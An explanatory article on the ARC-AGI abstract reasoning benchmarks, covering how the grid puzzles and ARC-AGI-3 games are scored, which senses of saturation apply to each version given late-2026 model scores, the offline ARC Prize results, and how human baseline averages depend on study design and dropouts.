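# Are the ARC Abstract Reasoning Benchmarks Saturated? Human Baselines and the Measurement of AI Progress

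## The ARC puzzles and how they are scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, or ARC-AGI, is a series of abstract reasoning tests for people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The solver must work out the hidden rule of an unfamiliar problem from very little evidence, then apply it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of fixed puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, builds the tests, tries them out on people and publishes the scores of AI models.

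A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A percentage on a benchmark means little unless the reader knows what a problem looks like, what counts as solving it, and which set of problems the solver faced. The versions of ARC-AGI differ in all three.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet set out the idea behind the tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that accompanied ARC-AGI-1. AI researchers had usually measured progress by skill at a particular task, such as a board game. Chollet objected that with enough training data, or enough human knowledge written into the program, a system can reach almost any level at Go and still be unable to learn anything else.

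Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how different they are from what the system has already seen, what the system knew beforehand (its "priors") and how much practice it had (its "experience"). Roughly, if two systems reach the same skill on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

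A test built on this definition has to keep both priors and experience small. ARC-AGI limits experience by giving the solver only a handful of examples per puzzle and by making every puzzle different, so that the answer to one does not reveal the answer to another. *PotARCin* (2026), which re-examines ARC-AGI-1, applies the definition to a single puzzle, with the examples as the experience and the rule the solver infers from them as the skill.

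The puzzles rely only on priors known as "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology that Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler used for the basic grasp of the world that people have from infancy. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the persistence of objects, the pursuit of goals, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry and whether two things connect. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world.

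These controls have limits. The tests assume human priors, so they measure human-like intelligence, not intelligence in general. Also, nobody outside a company can restrict how much experience its model gets in training. If a developer trains a model on many similar grids, Chollet's definition would count that experience against the model, but the score does not.

### A small puzzle, worked through

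ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a puzzle small enough to work through in words. All of the puzzle's grids are two cells by two. Numbers stand for colours, and 0 is the blank background.

In the first example, the input grid has a 1 in the top left corner and blanks elsewhere. The output grid is four 1s. The second input has a 4 in the bottom left corner, and its output is four 4s. The third has a 6 in the bottom left corner, and its output is four 6s. The solver then sees a test grid with an 8 in the bottom right corner and has to supply the output.

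The rule is to fill the whole grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, so the answer is four 8s. No example contains an 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right, so even here the solver must infer that neither the colour nor the position matters.

Real puzzles are bigger. A task usually has two to five example pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver chooses the height and width of the answer grid, then fills it in. An answer is correct only if the dimensions and every cell are right. In the small puzzle, three 8s and a blank would be wrong, and so would a three-by-three grid full of 8s. On a full-sized grid, one wrong cell in 900 fails the answer. Some teams track the share of correct cells while developing a system, but the official score gives no credit for partly correct answers.

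### Two attempts at every test grid

The official rules appear in the public repository of tasks, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. A solver, human or machine, gets two trials at each test grid, and the grid counts as solved if either answer is exactly right. Researchers write this two-attempt rule as "pass@2". (A later line in the same document gives three trials, but the scores that the foundation reports use two.)

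Solvers get two attempts because a few examples can fit more than one rule, sometimes by design. In the launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) explains that certain tasks have "explicit ambiguity", which a solver needs a second guess to settle. To take an invented case, suppose that in every example a shape slides to the left edge of the grid, which is also the nearest edge. If the shape in the test grid is closest to the right edge, "slide left" and "slide to the nearest edge" give different answers, and the examples don't show which is right. A solver who has noticed both rules can submit both answers. The second attempt also protects solvers against ambiguities and errors that the designers missed.

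Some tasks have more than one test grid, and the solver must get all of them right to solve the task. Among the candidate tasks the foundation tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test grid, 29% had two, 3% had three, and a handful had four. Extra grids make it less likely that a solver will pass with a lucky guess or a half-understood rule. They also mean that the share of test grids solved can differ from the share of tasks solved. A solver who got each grid right 80% of the time, independently, would solve only 64% of the tasks with two test grids. Published figures for people and models do not always use the same measure.

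### How ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, ten colours and exact-match scoring of ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles are different. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks use a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", which a program can sometimes find by brute force. In the first public contest, in 2020, entrants' programs tried combinations from a library of simple operations until one fitted the examples. For the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets, the foundation removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved. The new tasks generally have larger grids, with more objects and more ideas in each.

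Much of the added difficulty comes from rules that act together. In one task that Chollet and colleagues describe, the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. In another, the solver must place objects in order, because the position of each depends on where the previous one landed.

Other tasks have rules that depend on context. In one, the solver extracts some shapes and stacks them at the side of the grid, but a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right. Someone who notices the stacking but misses the cue will get the answer wrong. Some tasks also use symbols that have meaning only within the puzzle. In one, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number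 of holes.

The designers chose these features partly by studying where the AI reasoning models of the time failed. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore harder specifically in the areas where those models were weak, and the same features may not be as hard for people.

### An ARC-AGI-3 game

The player in ARC-AGI-3 has to find the evidence that a grid puzzle would provide all at once. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a collection of handmade, turn-based games with no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. The start screen of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game* reads, "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal."

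The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player takes one action and receives the next grid, or a short run of grids if something on the screen is moving. Nothing changes between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the controls are four direction keys, a fifth key whose effect varies from game to game, a click on any cell, an undo, and a reset. Each game uses only some of these and shows the player which ones. If a game uses clicking, the player still has to discover which cells respond.

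In ls20, one of the first public games, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object, putting the symbol through various transformations along the way so that it matches. New players start out knowing none of this. By pressing keys and watching what changes, they gradually work out which object the keys control, what alters the symbol, and what ends the level. The designers gave the game a meaningless four-character name so that the title would not hint at the goal.

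Every game has at least six levels, according to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first level is an easy, wordless tutorial. Each game contains several mechanics, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. They again allowed only core knowledge, which here includes intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and recognising that some objects act with a purpose. They ruled out letters, numerals, pictures of recognisable things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

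To check that two games were different enough, the designers also looked for a single program that solved both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, they judged the games too similar. To guard against levels that could be solved by chance, they ran random button presses for a million steps and required that these solve no level after the tutorial.

ARC-AGI-3 is also scored differently from the grid puzzles. Its score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human reference count. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 means that the solver got half the tasks right, but a player could finish every level of ARC-AGI-3 and still score 50% by taking more actions than the human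 reference count.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

If a puzzle was in a model's training data, solving it is not evidence that the model can learn. The foundation therefore keeps some tasks hidden and divides each version of the benchmark into sets with different degrees of secrecy.

| Version | Public, for training | Public, for evaluation or demonstration | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
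| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private set exists because most leading models run only on their developers' computers. To test such a model, the foundation has to send the hidden tasks to the company's servers, which risks a leak. The foundation added this set to ARC-AGI-1 only in mid-2024. The private set is for the ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, where entrants submit self-contained programs that run without internet access. A published score for a commercial model therefore normally comes from either the semi-private set or public tasks that may have been in the model's training data.

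A score on one set predicts a score on another better in some versions of ARC than in others. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 have generally been easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, they divided the tasks among the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. For ARC-AGI-3, however, the foundation made the hidden games considerably harder than the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics. It has also released a program that beats every public game by replaying recorded human moves. For these reasons, the foundation keeps public-set results off its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

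### The ARC Prize Foundation

Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize in 2024 as a contest to draw attention to the benchmark, which was then fairly obscure. In January 2025 they announced the ARC Prize Foundation, whose president is Greg Kamradt. The foundation describes its mission as speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It also holds that larger versions of existing models will not be enough to reach AGI, a claim that others dispute.

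The foundation handles nearly every step, from creating the puzzles to publishing the scores. Its staff and partners write the grid tasks, and an in-house studio makes the games. It pays members of the public to attempt the puzzles in supervised sessions, and includes a puzzle in the hidden sets only if at least two people have solved it. It then tests the commercial models and publishes their scores and the cost of each run. This gives the results a consistency that scattered outside studies lack. It also means that one organisation, with a stated view about what AI cannot yet do, selects the tasks and sets the human baseline.

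That line is the human baseline, the human result that a model's score is compared with. The foundation has used more than one baseline, and outside researchers have measured others.

The other choice that can change a score is the harness, the software that gives a model the task and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The harness matters little for a grid puzzle, because the whole task fits into one message. It matters much more in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where each grid has 4,096 cells and a full record of past turns soon exceeds what a model can take in at once. The harness therefore largely determines what information the model still has about its earlier moves.

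## What saturation means, and where the three benchmarks stand

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the AI news site The Decoder was already describing ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as "effectively saturated". Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, the best models had reached the top of its scale too, at least in one test setup.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer show the differences it was built to show. But people use the word for several conditions, and a benchmark can meet one without meeting the others.

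### Four senses of the word

In the simplest sense, a benchmark is saturated when scores are near the maximum. If the best model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, a better model can answer at most two more.

Others call a benchmark saturated when models match or exceed a human baseline. That baseline depends on who took the test and how researchers combined their results, so two writers can disagree about whether the same model score shows saturation.

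In a third sense, a benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close together that the differences could easily be due to chance. This can happen at any level of performance, whether the models all score about 40% or about 98%.

Finally, the remaining errors may come from the test rather than the models. An answer key may be wrong, or a puzzle may have more reasonable answers than the solver has attempts. The highest meaningful score is then below 100%, so there is less room for improvement than the scores suggest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

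A test can be saturated in one sense but not in another. Suppose a test asks solvers to name the bird in each of 100 photographs. Keen amateurs average 70, and four models score 74, 80, 86 and 91. The test is saturated in the second sense because every model beats the amateurs, but it still separates the models well and the best score is some way from 100. Then an ornithologist checks the photographs and finds that nine have the wrong label. A model that recognised every bird would score 91, so the best model may have no room to improve. For that model, the test is saturated in the fourth sense, even though its score is below 100.

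### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and based their definition on the third sense. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically alike and score close to the highest level observed. If the top models are alike but could plausibly score much higher, they call the benchmark "stagnated". They leave human performance out of the definition, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and partly because models can still differ from one another after they surpass people.

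They also propose a saturation index between 0 and 1, defined as exp(−R²). R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when all five scores are identical and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

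The figure of 29 is rough. To calculate the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. A benchmark of 120 tasks is therefore treated as if it had about 11. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

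They also said ARC-AGI remained unsaturated. But they relied on developers' reports up to November 2025, and the leaderboards they reproduce feature models such as GPT-5. Scores have risen a lot since then.

### The scores in November 2026

ARC Prize publishes a table of results for all three benchmarks. Its newest entry, dated 20 November 2026, is Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that did not change the top places. This selection lists the leading models and a few weaker ones for contrast, ordered by ARC-AGI-2 score.

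| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 | OpenAI | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 29 September | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
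| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | 98.5% | 93.3% | — |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
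| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 20 November | 84.5% | 49.3% | — |

The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores come from runs with a provider adapter, which uses the developer's own memory features. The same models score much lower in the standard harness.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the last 1.5%

Ten entries in ARC Prize's full table share the top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. Claude Fable 5 was the first to reach it, on 9 June 2026. The top score then did not change for more than five months, while the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 89.2% to 95.8%.

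ARC-AGI-1 is therefore saturated in the first and third senses. With the top five scores equal, the index that Akhtar and colleagues use would be exactly 1. The tie hides real differences between the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash matches GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but trails it by 6.6 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 65 points on ARC-AGI-3.

The makeup of the unsolved 1.5% is less clear. The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so 98.5% isn't a whole number of tasks. Nearly every score in the ARC-AGI-1 column is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that a model gets half credit for solving one of a task's two test grids. If so, each of the ten models lost the equivalent of a task and a half, which could be one whole task and half of another, or half of each of three tasks.

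The most likely explanation for these losses is that the models all failed on the same few test grids. If ten models each failed tasks at random, with a 1.5% chance per task, about two would get a perfect score, and most of the others would miss one, two or three tasks. But no model has a perfect score, and ten have the same total.

That might happen for at least three reasons. The stored answer could be wrong. The examples could fit so many rules that two attempts don't cover them. Or the grids could be sound but difficult for all current models, because developers build and train them in similar ways. Only the first two reasons would make ARC-AGI-1 saturated in the fourth sense.

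The results table gives totals without listing the failed tasks, and the foundation keeps the tasks hidden, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The foundation could find out by giving the failed tasks to a fresh group of people. If most of them produced the stored answer, the models would be at fault. If they split between several answers or agreed on a different one, the problem would be in the task. Either way, models have so little left to gain on ARC-AGI-1 that it can measure almost no further progress.

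### ARC-AGI-2 and the size of a two-point lead

The ARC-AGI-2 scores are also near the maximum, but they do not have the same hard limit. The best score was 92.5% in July, 95.0% in September and 95.8% in November. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so each is worth about 0.83 percentage points. GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon seven, and Claude Fable 5.2 seven and a half. GPT-6.2's lead of about two points over each of the other models is therefore two or three tasks.

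Would the order be the same on another 120 puzzles? The tasks in the set are a sample of all the puzzles of this kind that the designers might have written, and some samples suit a model better than others. If a model would solve a share p of all such puzzles, the standard error of its score on n of them is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a true score of 95% and 120 tasks, that is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 120) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points.

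Such a model would score between roughly 91% and 99% about 19 times in 20. Every model in the table from GPT-6.2 down to Gemini 4 Argon falls within that range.

Comparing two models is even less certain, because both scores have sampling error. If the models had faced separate sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, and one model would have to lead by about 5.5 points, or nearly seven tasks, for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual convention. GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.1 points. For that lead to be significant at the same two percentages, the sets would need about 870 tasks each.

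The gap sounds larger when expressed as a percentage of errors. GPT-6.2 made a third fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2, but the difference is only two and a half tasks, since GPT-6.2 failed five and Claude Fable 5.2 failed seven and a half.

The top five ARC-AGI-2 scores give 0.95 on the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues propose, which is very high saturation. Using the ordinary standard error instead of their square-root version lowers the index to 0.59, which is moderate saturation. Under both calculations, the gap between the first and fifth scores is smaller than chance would typically produce.

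#### Comparing models task by task

The calculation for separate sets discards useful information, because the models faced the same 120 tasks. When comparing two models, only the tasks that one solved and the other failed give evidence about which is better.

Suppose model A fails five tasks and model B fails seven. If B fails the same five tasks as A plus two more, the models differ on only two tasks, both of which A solves. B then looks like a slightly weaker version of A, and the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.2 points. If the models fail completely different tasks, A solves seven that B fails, and B solves five that A fails. They then look like models with different strengths, and the standard error is about 2.9 points, even though the totals are the same.

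Even the first case wouldn't prove that A was better. If the two models were equally good, each task on which they differed would be like a coin toss, and two tosses land the same way half the time. If B failed the same five tasks as A and six others, A's five-point lead would still be within the range of chance if we treated the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. A task-by-task comparison would make the lead fairly convincing, because six tosses land the same way only about 3% of the time.

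This kind of comparison is also relevant to the fourth sense of saturation. If the leading models all failed the same four puzzles, those puzzles would be worth checking for flaws. If each model failed different ones, most of the puzzles would clearly be solvable, and the failures would be due to the models rather than the puzzles.

There is already some evidence on this for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous year's contest, concludes from the foundation's human study that people with no prior training can solve every task. At least two people solved each hidden task, so a plainly wrong answer key is unlikely, because both would have had to produce the same wrong grid. Ambiguity is harder to rule out, since two people might have found the designer's rule while others, just as reasonably, chose a different one.

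#### What the close scores hide

ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models from the leaders, although the leaders' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. Inkling 2 Mini and GPT-6.2 are 14 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 and more than 46 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 can therefore still be useful to developers of small, cheap models.

Close scores on one benchmark also don't mean that models have similar abilities. GPT-5.6 leads Gemini 4 Argon by about one point on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46%. Some of this gap may come from the test setup, because the foundation started reporting both setups only in September, after GPT-5.6's entry. But even in the standard harness, Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the competition results (Faisal, 2026).

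### ARC-AGI-3, saturated in one setup

With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09%. In this setup the benchmark is saturated in the first sense. The second sense is hard to distinguish from the first here, because the human reference count sets the top of the scale. The fourth sense doesn't apply, because a score of 100% leaves no errors that faulty games could have caused.

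Whether ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2, but that GPT-6.2 scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, shows the same loss of resolution within a single model. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings for the amount of reasoning between moves. With the adapter, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the longest reasoning did not give the best result. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Researchers can therefore learn very little about how much extra reasoning helps from the adapter scores, but a good deal from the standard harness scores.

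The simple formula for standard error does not apply to ARC-AGI-3, since a player can get partial credit for a level. The number of games still limits what we can conclude from small differences in score. The semi-private set has only 55 games, and levels of the same game share mechanics, so they aren't independent tests. If every game counts equally, failing one completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, and GPT-6.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is about half that.

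### The offline competition

Systems in the annual ARC Prize competition run offline, so services such as GPT and Claude cannot take part. Under the 2026 rules, teams must also open-source their solutions before they receive official private scores.

Competition entries also run on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries that ran for twelve hours on four data-centre graphics cards for ARC-AGI-2, and for nine hours on one card for ARC-AGI-3. Notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* put the computing budget for competition entries at $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task.

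The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private set. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, and shared a $150,000 bonus pool. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

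A rise of 67 points is far too large to be sampling error. The contest also grew, from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025 to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two 2026 contests. With that many entries, the winner probably had some luck, so 91.25% may slightly overstate how well Chen's system would do on new puzzles. But three other teams also passed 85%, which luck cannot explain.

The result also narrows the gap between open and commercial systems. Chen's score is 4.6 points below GPT-6.2's, but GPT-6.2 was tested on the semi-private set and Chen's system on the private one, which the foundation matched closely for human difficulty. Because the tasks differ, the systems can't be compared task by task. The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so these two scores don't establish that the commercial model is better, though it may well be.

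Offline systems had more trouble with ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The winning score was well below the best commercial scores, but Tufa Labs had far fewer resources. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Systems that must run on one graphics card still have plenty of room to improve on ARC-AGI-3.

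#### How an offline entry reached the high eighties

Frieder's account illustrates what the top teams had to do. The system used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To fit it onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at very low precision, then trained the compressed version to recover lost performance.

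For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model independently wrote small programs to turn the input grids into the output grids and tested them on the examples. The system then inspected the results and revised the candidate answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tried short series of moves to test its guesses, then kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code.

Frieder reports scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and attributes them to many such choices together. Both scores come from Kaggle's public leaderboard, which ranks entries while a contest is under way. Teams can see their public scores and adjust their systems, so these scores are not comparable with final scores on the private set. Frieder's 75.56% therefore does not mean that his system beat the winning entry, which scored 72.56%.

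Much smaller systems still score far below the maximum. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning system, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Systems of this size can still differ by a few points on ARC-AGI-2 without nearing a ceiling, but the sampling error is larger than near the top, at about 4 points for a score of 30%.

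The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, a successor for the strongest models. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

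## The average person's score on the grid puzzles

The average human score is the mean share of tasks that individual participants solve. For the ARC grid puzzles, published averages range from 60% to almost 90%, and one critic has calculated about 50%. The studies differed in who took part, which puzzles they used, how many attempts they allowed, and how they handled people who stopped early.

A single set of results can produce several averages. Suppose Ana tries ten tasks and solves nine, while Ben tries two of the same tasks, fails both and stops. Ana's score is 90% and Ben's is 0%, so the average person scored 45%. Across both people, nine of the twelve attempts succeeded, or 75%. If a researcher works out the success rate on each task and averages those rates, the result is 80%, assuming Ana solved the two tasks that Ben failed. If the eight tasks Ben never tried count as failures,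 the success rate is nine out of twenty, or 45%.

These averages are close when everyone gets the same number of randomly chosen tasks and finishes them, which has rarely happened in studies of ARC.

### All 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of people on ARC-AGI-1 and covers every public task. The study recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small jobs for pay. Of these, 783 worked on the 400 training tasks and 946 on the 400 evaluation tasks. The study later appeared in *Scientific Data* as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025).

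Participants watched animated instructions, solved an easy practice task and answered questions about the rules. Each participant then received five random tasks from either the training set or the evaluation set. The first 241 people received ten, but the researchers halved the number to discourage dropouts. About 12 people completed each training task and about 10 completed each evaluation task. Participants had up to three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. In the few tasks with more than one test grid, they had to solve only the first.

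Participants received $10 regardless of their results, and another $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen task and adequately described its rule in words.

| Attempts allowed | Training set, average | Evaluation set, average | Evaluation set, range allowing for dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 41.6% to 54.6% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 52.4% to 65.4% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 55.9% to 68.9% |

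People found the evaluation tasks clearly harder, even though they spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds on each attempt, compared with 4 minutes 19 seconds for training tasks. LeGris and colleagues could not say exactly why. The evaluation tasks have larger answer grids, but within that set, people did about as well on large grids as on small ones.

The well-known human averages of 76.2% and 64.2% are based on three attempts per puzzle, while AI models get two. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 listed the average person at 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 next to two-attempt scores for models, although the human average with two attempts is 60.2%.

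Scores also varied widely, so the 64.2% average does not describe a typical participant. On the evaluation set, 33.8% of participants solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on every task, only about 11% of people would solve five out of five, and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of those who solved none may have given up after a task or two, but people still clearly differed a great deal.

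### How dropouts turn 64.2% into a range

On the evaluation set, 242 of the 946 participants left before finishing, which removed 13.3% of the results the researchers had expected to collect. The average of 64.2% covers only the tasks that people completed. To see how much the missing results could matter, LeGris and colleagues filled them in under two extreme assumptions.

For the low estimate, the researchers assumed that people would have failed every task they left undone. For someone who had completed three tasks out of five, for example, they drew two more tasks at random and marked both as failures. After doing this for everyone who left early, they calculated the success rate on each task and averaged across tasks. They repeated the random draw 1,000 times, which gave 55.9%. For the high estimate, they marked every missing task as a success instead, which gave 68.9%.

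A short calculation gives almost the same answer. Let *a* be the average on completed tasks and *m* the missing share. Then

lowest average = *a*(1 − *m*) = 0.642 × 0.867 ≈ 55.7%

highest average = *a*(1 − *m*) + *m* = 0.557 + 0.133 ≈ 69.0%.

The range is about 13 points wide, the same as the share of results missing because of dropouts. Unlike a usual margin of error, it leaves out chance variation in which people took part and which tasks were in the set. That variation adds far less uncertainty than the dropouts do. The success rates of the 400 evaluation tasks have a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is only about 1.1 points.

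LeGris and colleagues regard both extremes as somewhat unrealistic. Some people leave online studies because they are stuck, but others run out of time or have a browser crash. The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range. About 26% of participants left the evaluation study early, compared with 11% for the easier training tasks, which suggests that difficulty drove some of them away. The evaluation sessions also took longer, so impatience may have played a part. If the people who left would have solved their missing tasks at half the usual rate, the average would be about 60%.

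For the training set, the range is only 73.3% to 77.2%.

### Smaller studies with higher averages

Before this study, the human score usually cited for ARC-AGI-1 was 83.8%. It came from *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), the first published experiment to test people on these puzzles. They recruited 95 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each 10 tasks from a pool of 40, with three attempts per task. They paid $7.50, plus a possible $1 bonus on terms much like those of the later study.

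The choice of tasks explains much of the difference from 64.2%. All 40 came from the easier training set, so the later study's 76.2% is the fairer comparison. Johnson and colleagues also used only tasks with one test grid and an answer no larger than 15 by 15 cells. In the full training set, people tended to do better on tasks with smaller answer grids, but the correlation was weak.

A sample of 40 tasks can also be easy by chance. Given how much the training tasks vary in difficulty, the average score on 40 random ones would typically differ from the average on all of them by about 3.4 points. The gap between 83.8% and 76.2% is a little over twice that, so chance could explain some of it but probably not all.

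The program that won the 2020 ARC contest solved 21% of the contest's hidden tasks but 57.5% of the 40 tasks that Johnson and colleagues used, which is another hint that those 40 were easy. This comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, since contestants could study the training tasks while writing their programs.

Dropouts had little effect on the 2021 result. Each task averaged 23.5 participants, compared with the 23.75 expected if all 95 people had done 10 tasks each.

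#### The same tasks with different people

More recently, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments that gave different groups of people the same 75 training tasks, in which the output grid is the same size as the input. The first group was 40 people recruited through a university job board, who were each paid $30 and supervised over a video call. They solved 89.5% of the tasks on average. The second group, 220 Mechanical Turk workers, solved 80.1%. Both groups had three attempts at each task.

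The choice of participants may therefore change the average by nearly 10 points. But the online group also worked under different conditions, any of which could have lowered its scores. These workers received only $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved task. Nobody watched them, and they had to switch between two screens to see the examples and draw an answer, while the first group saw everything at once.

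The online average would have been lower still if Ahn and colleagues had kept all 233 workers they recruited. They excluded the 13 who solved ten tasks or fewer because they considered such data poor. Some of the 13 may not have been trying, and others may have found the puzzles too hard. Including them would have lowered the average by at most about 4.5 points, even if they had all scored zero.

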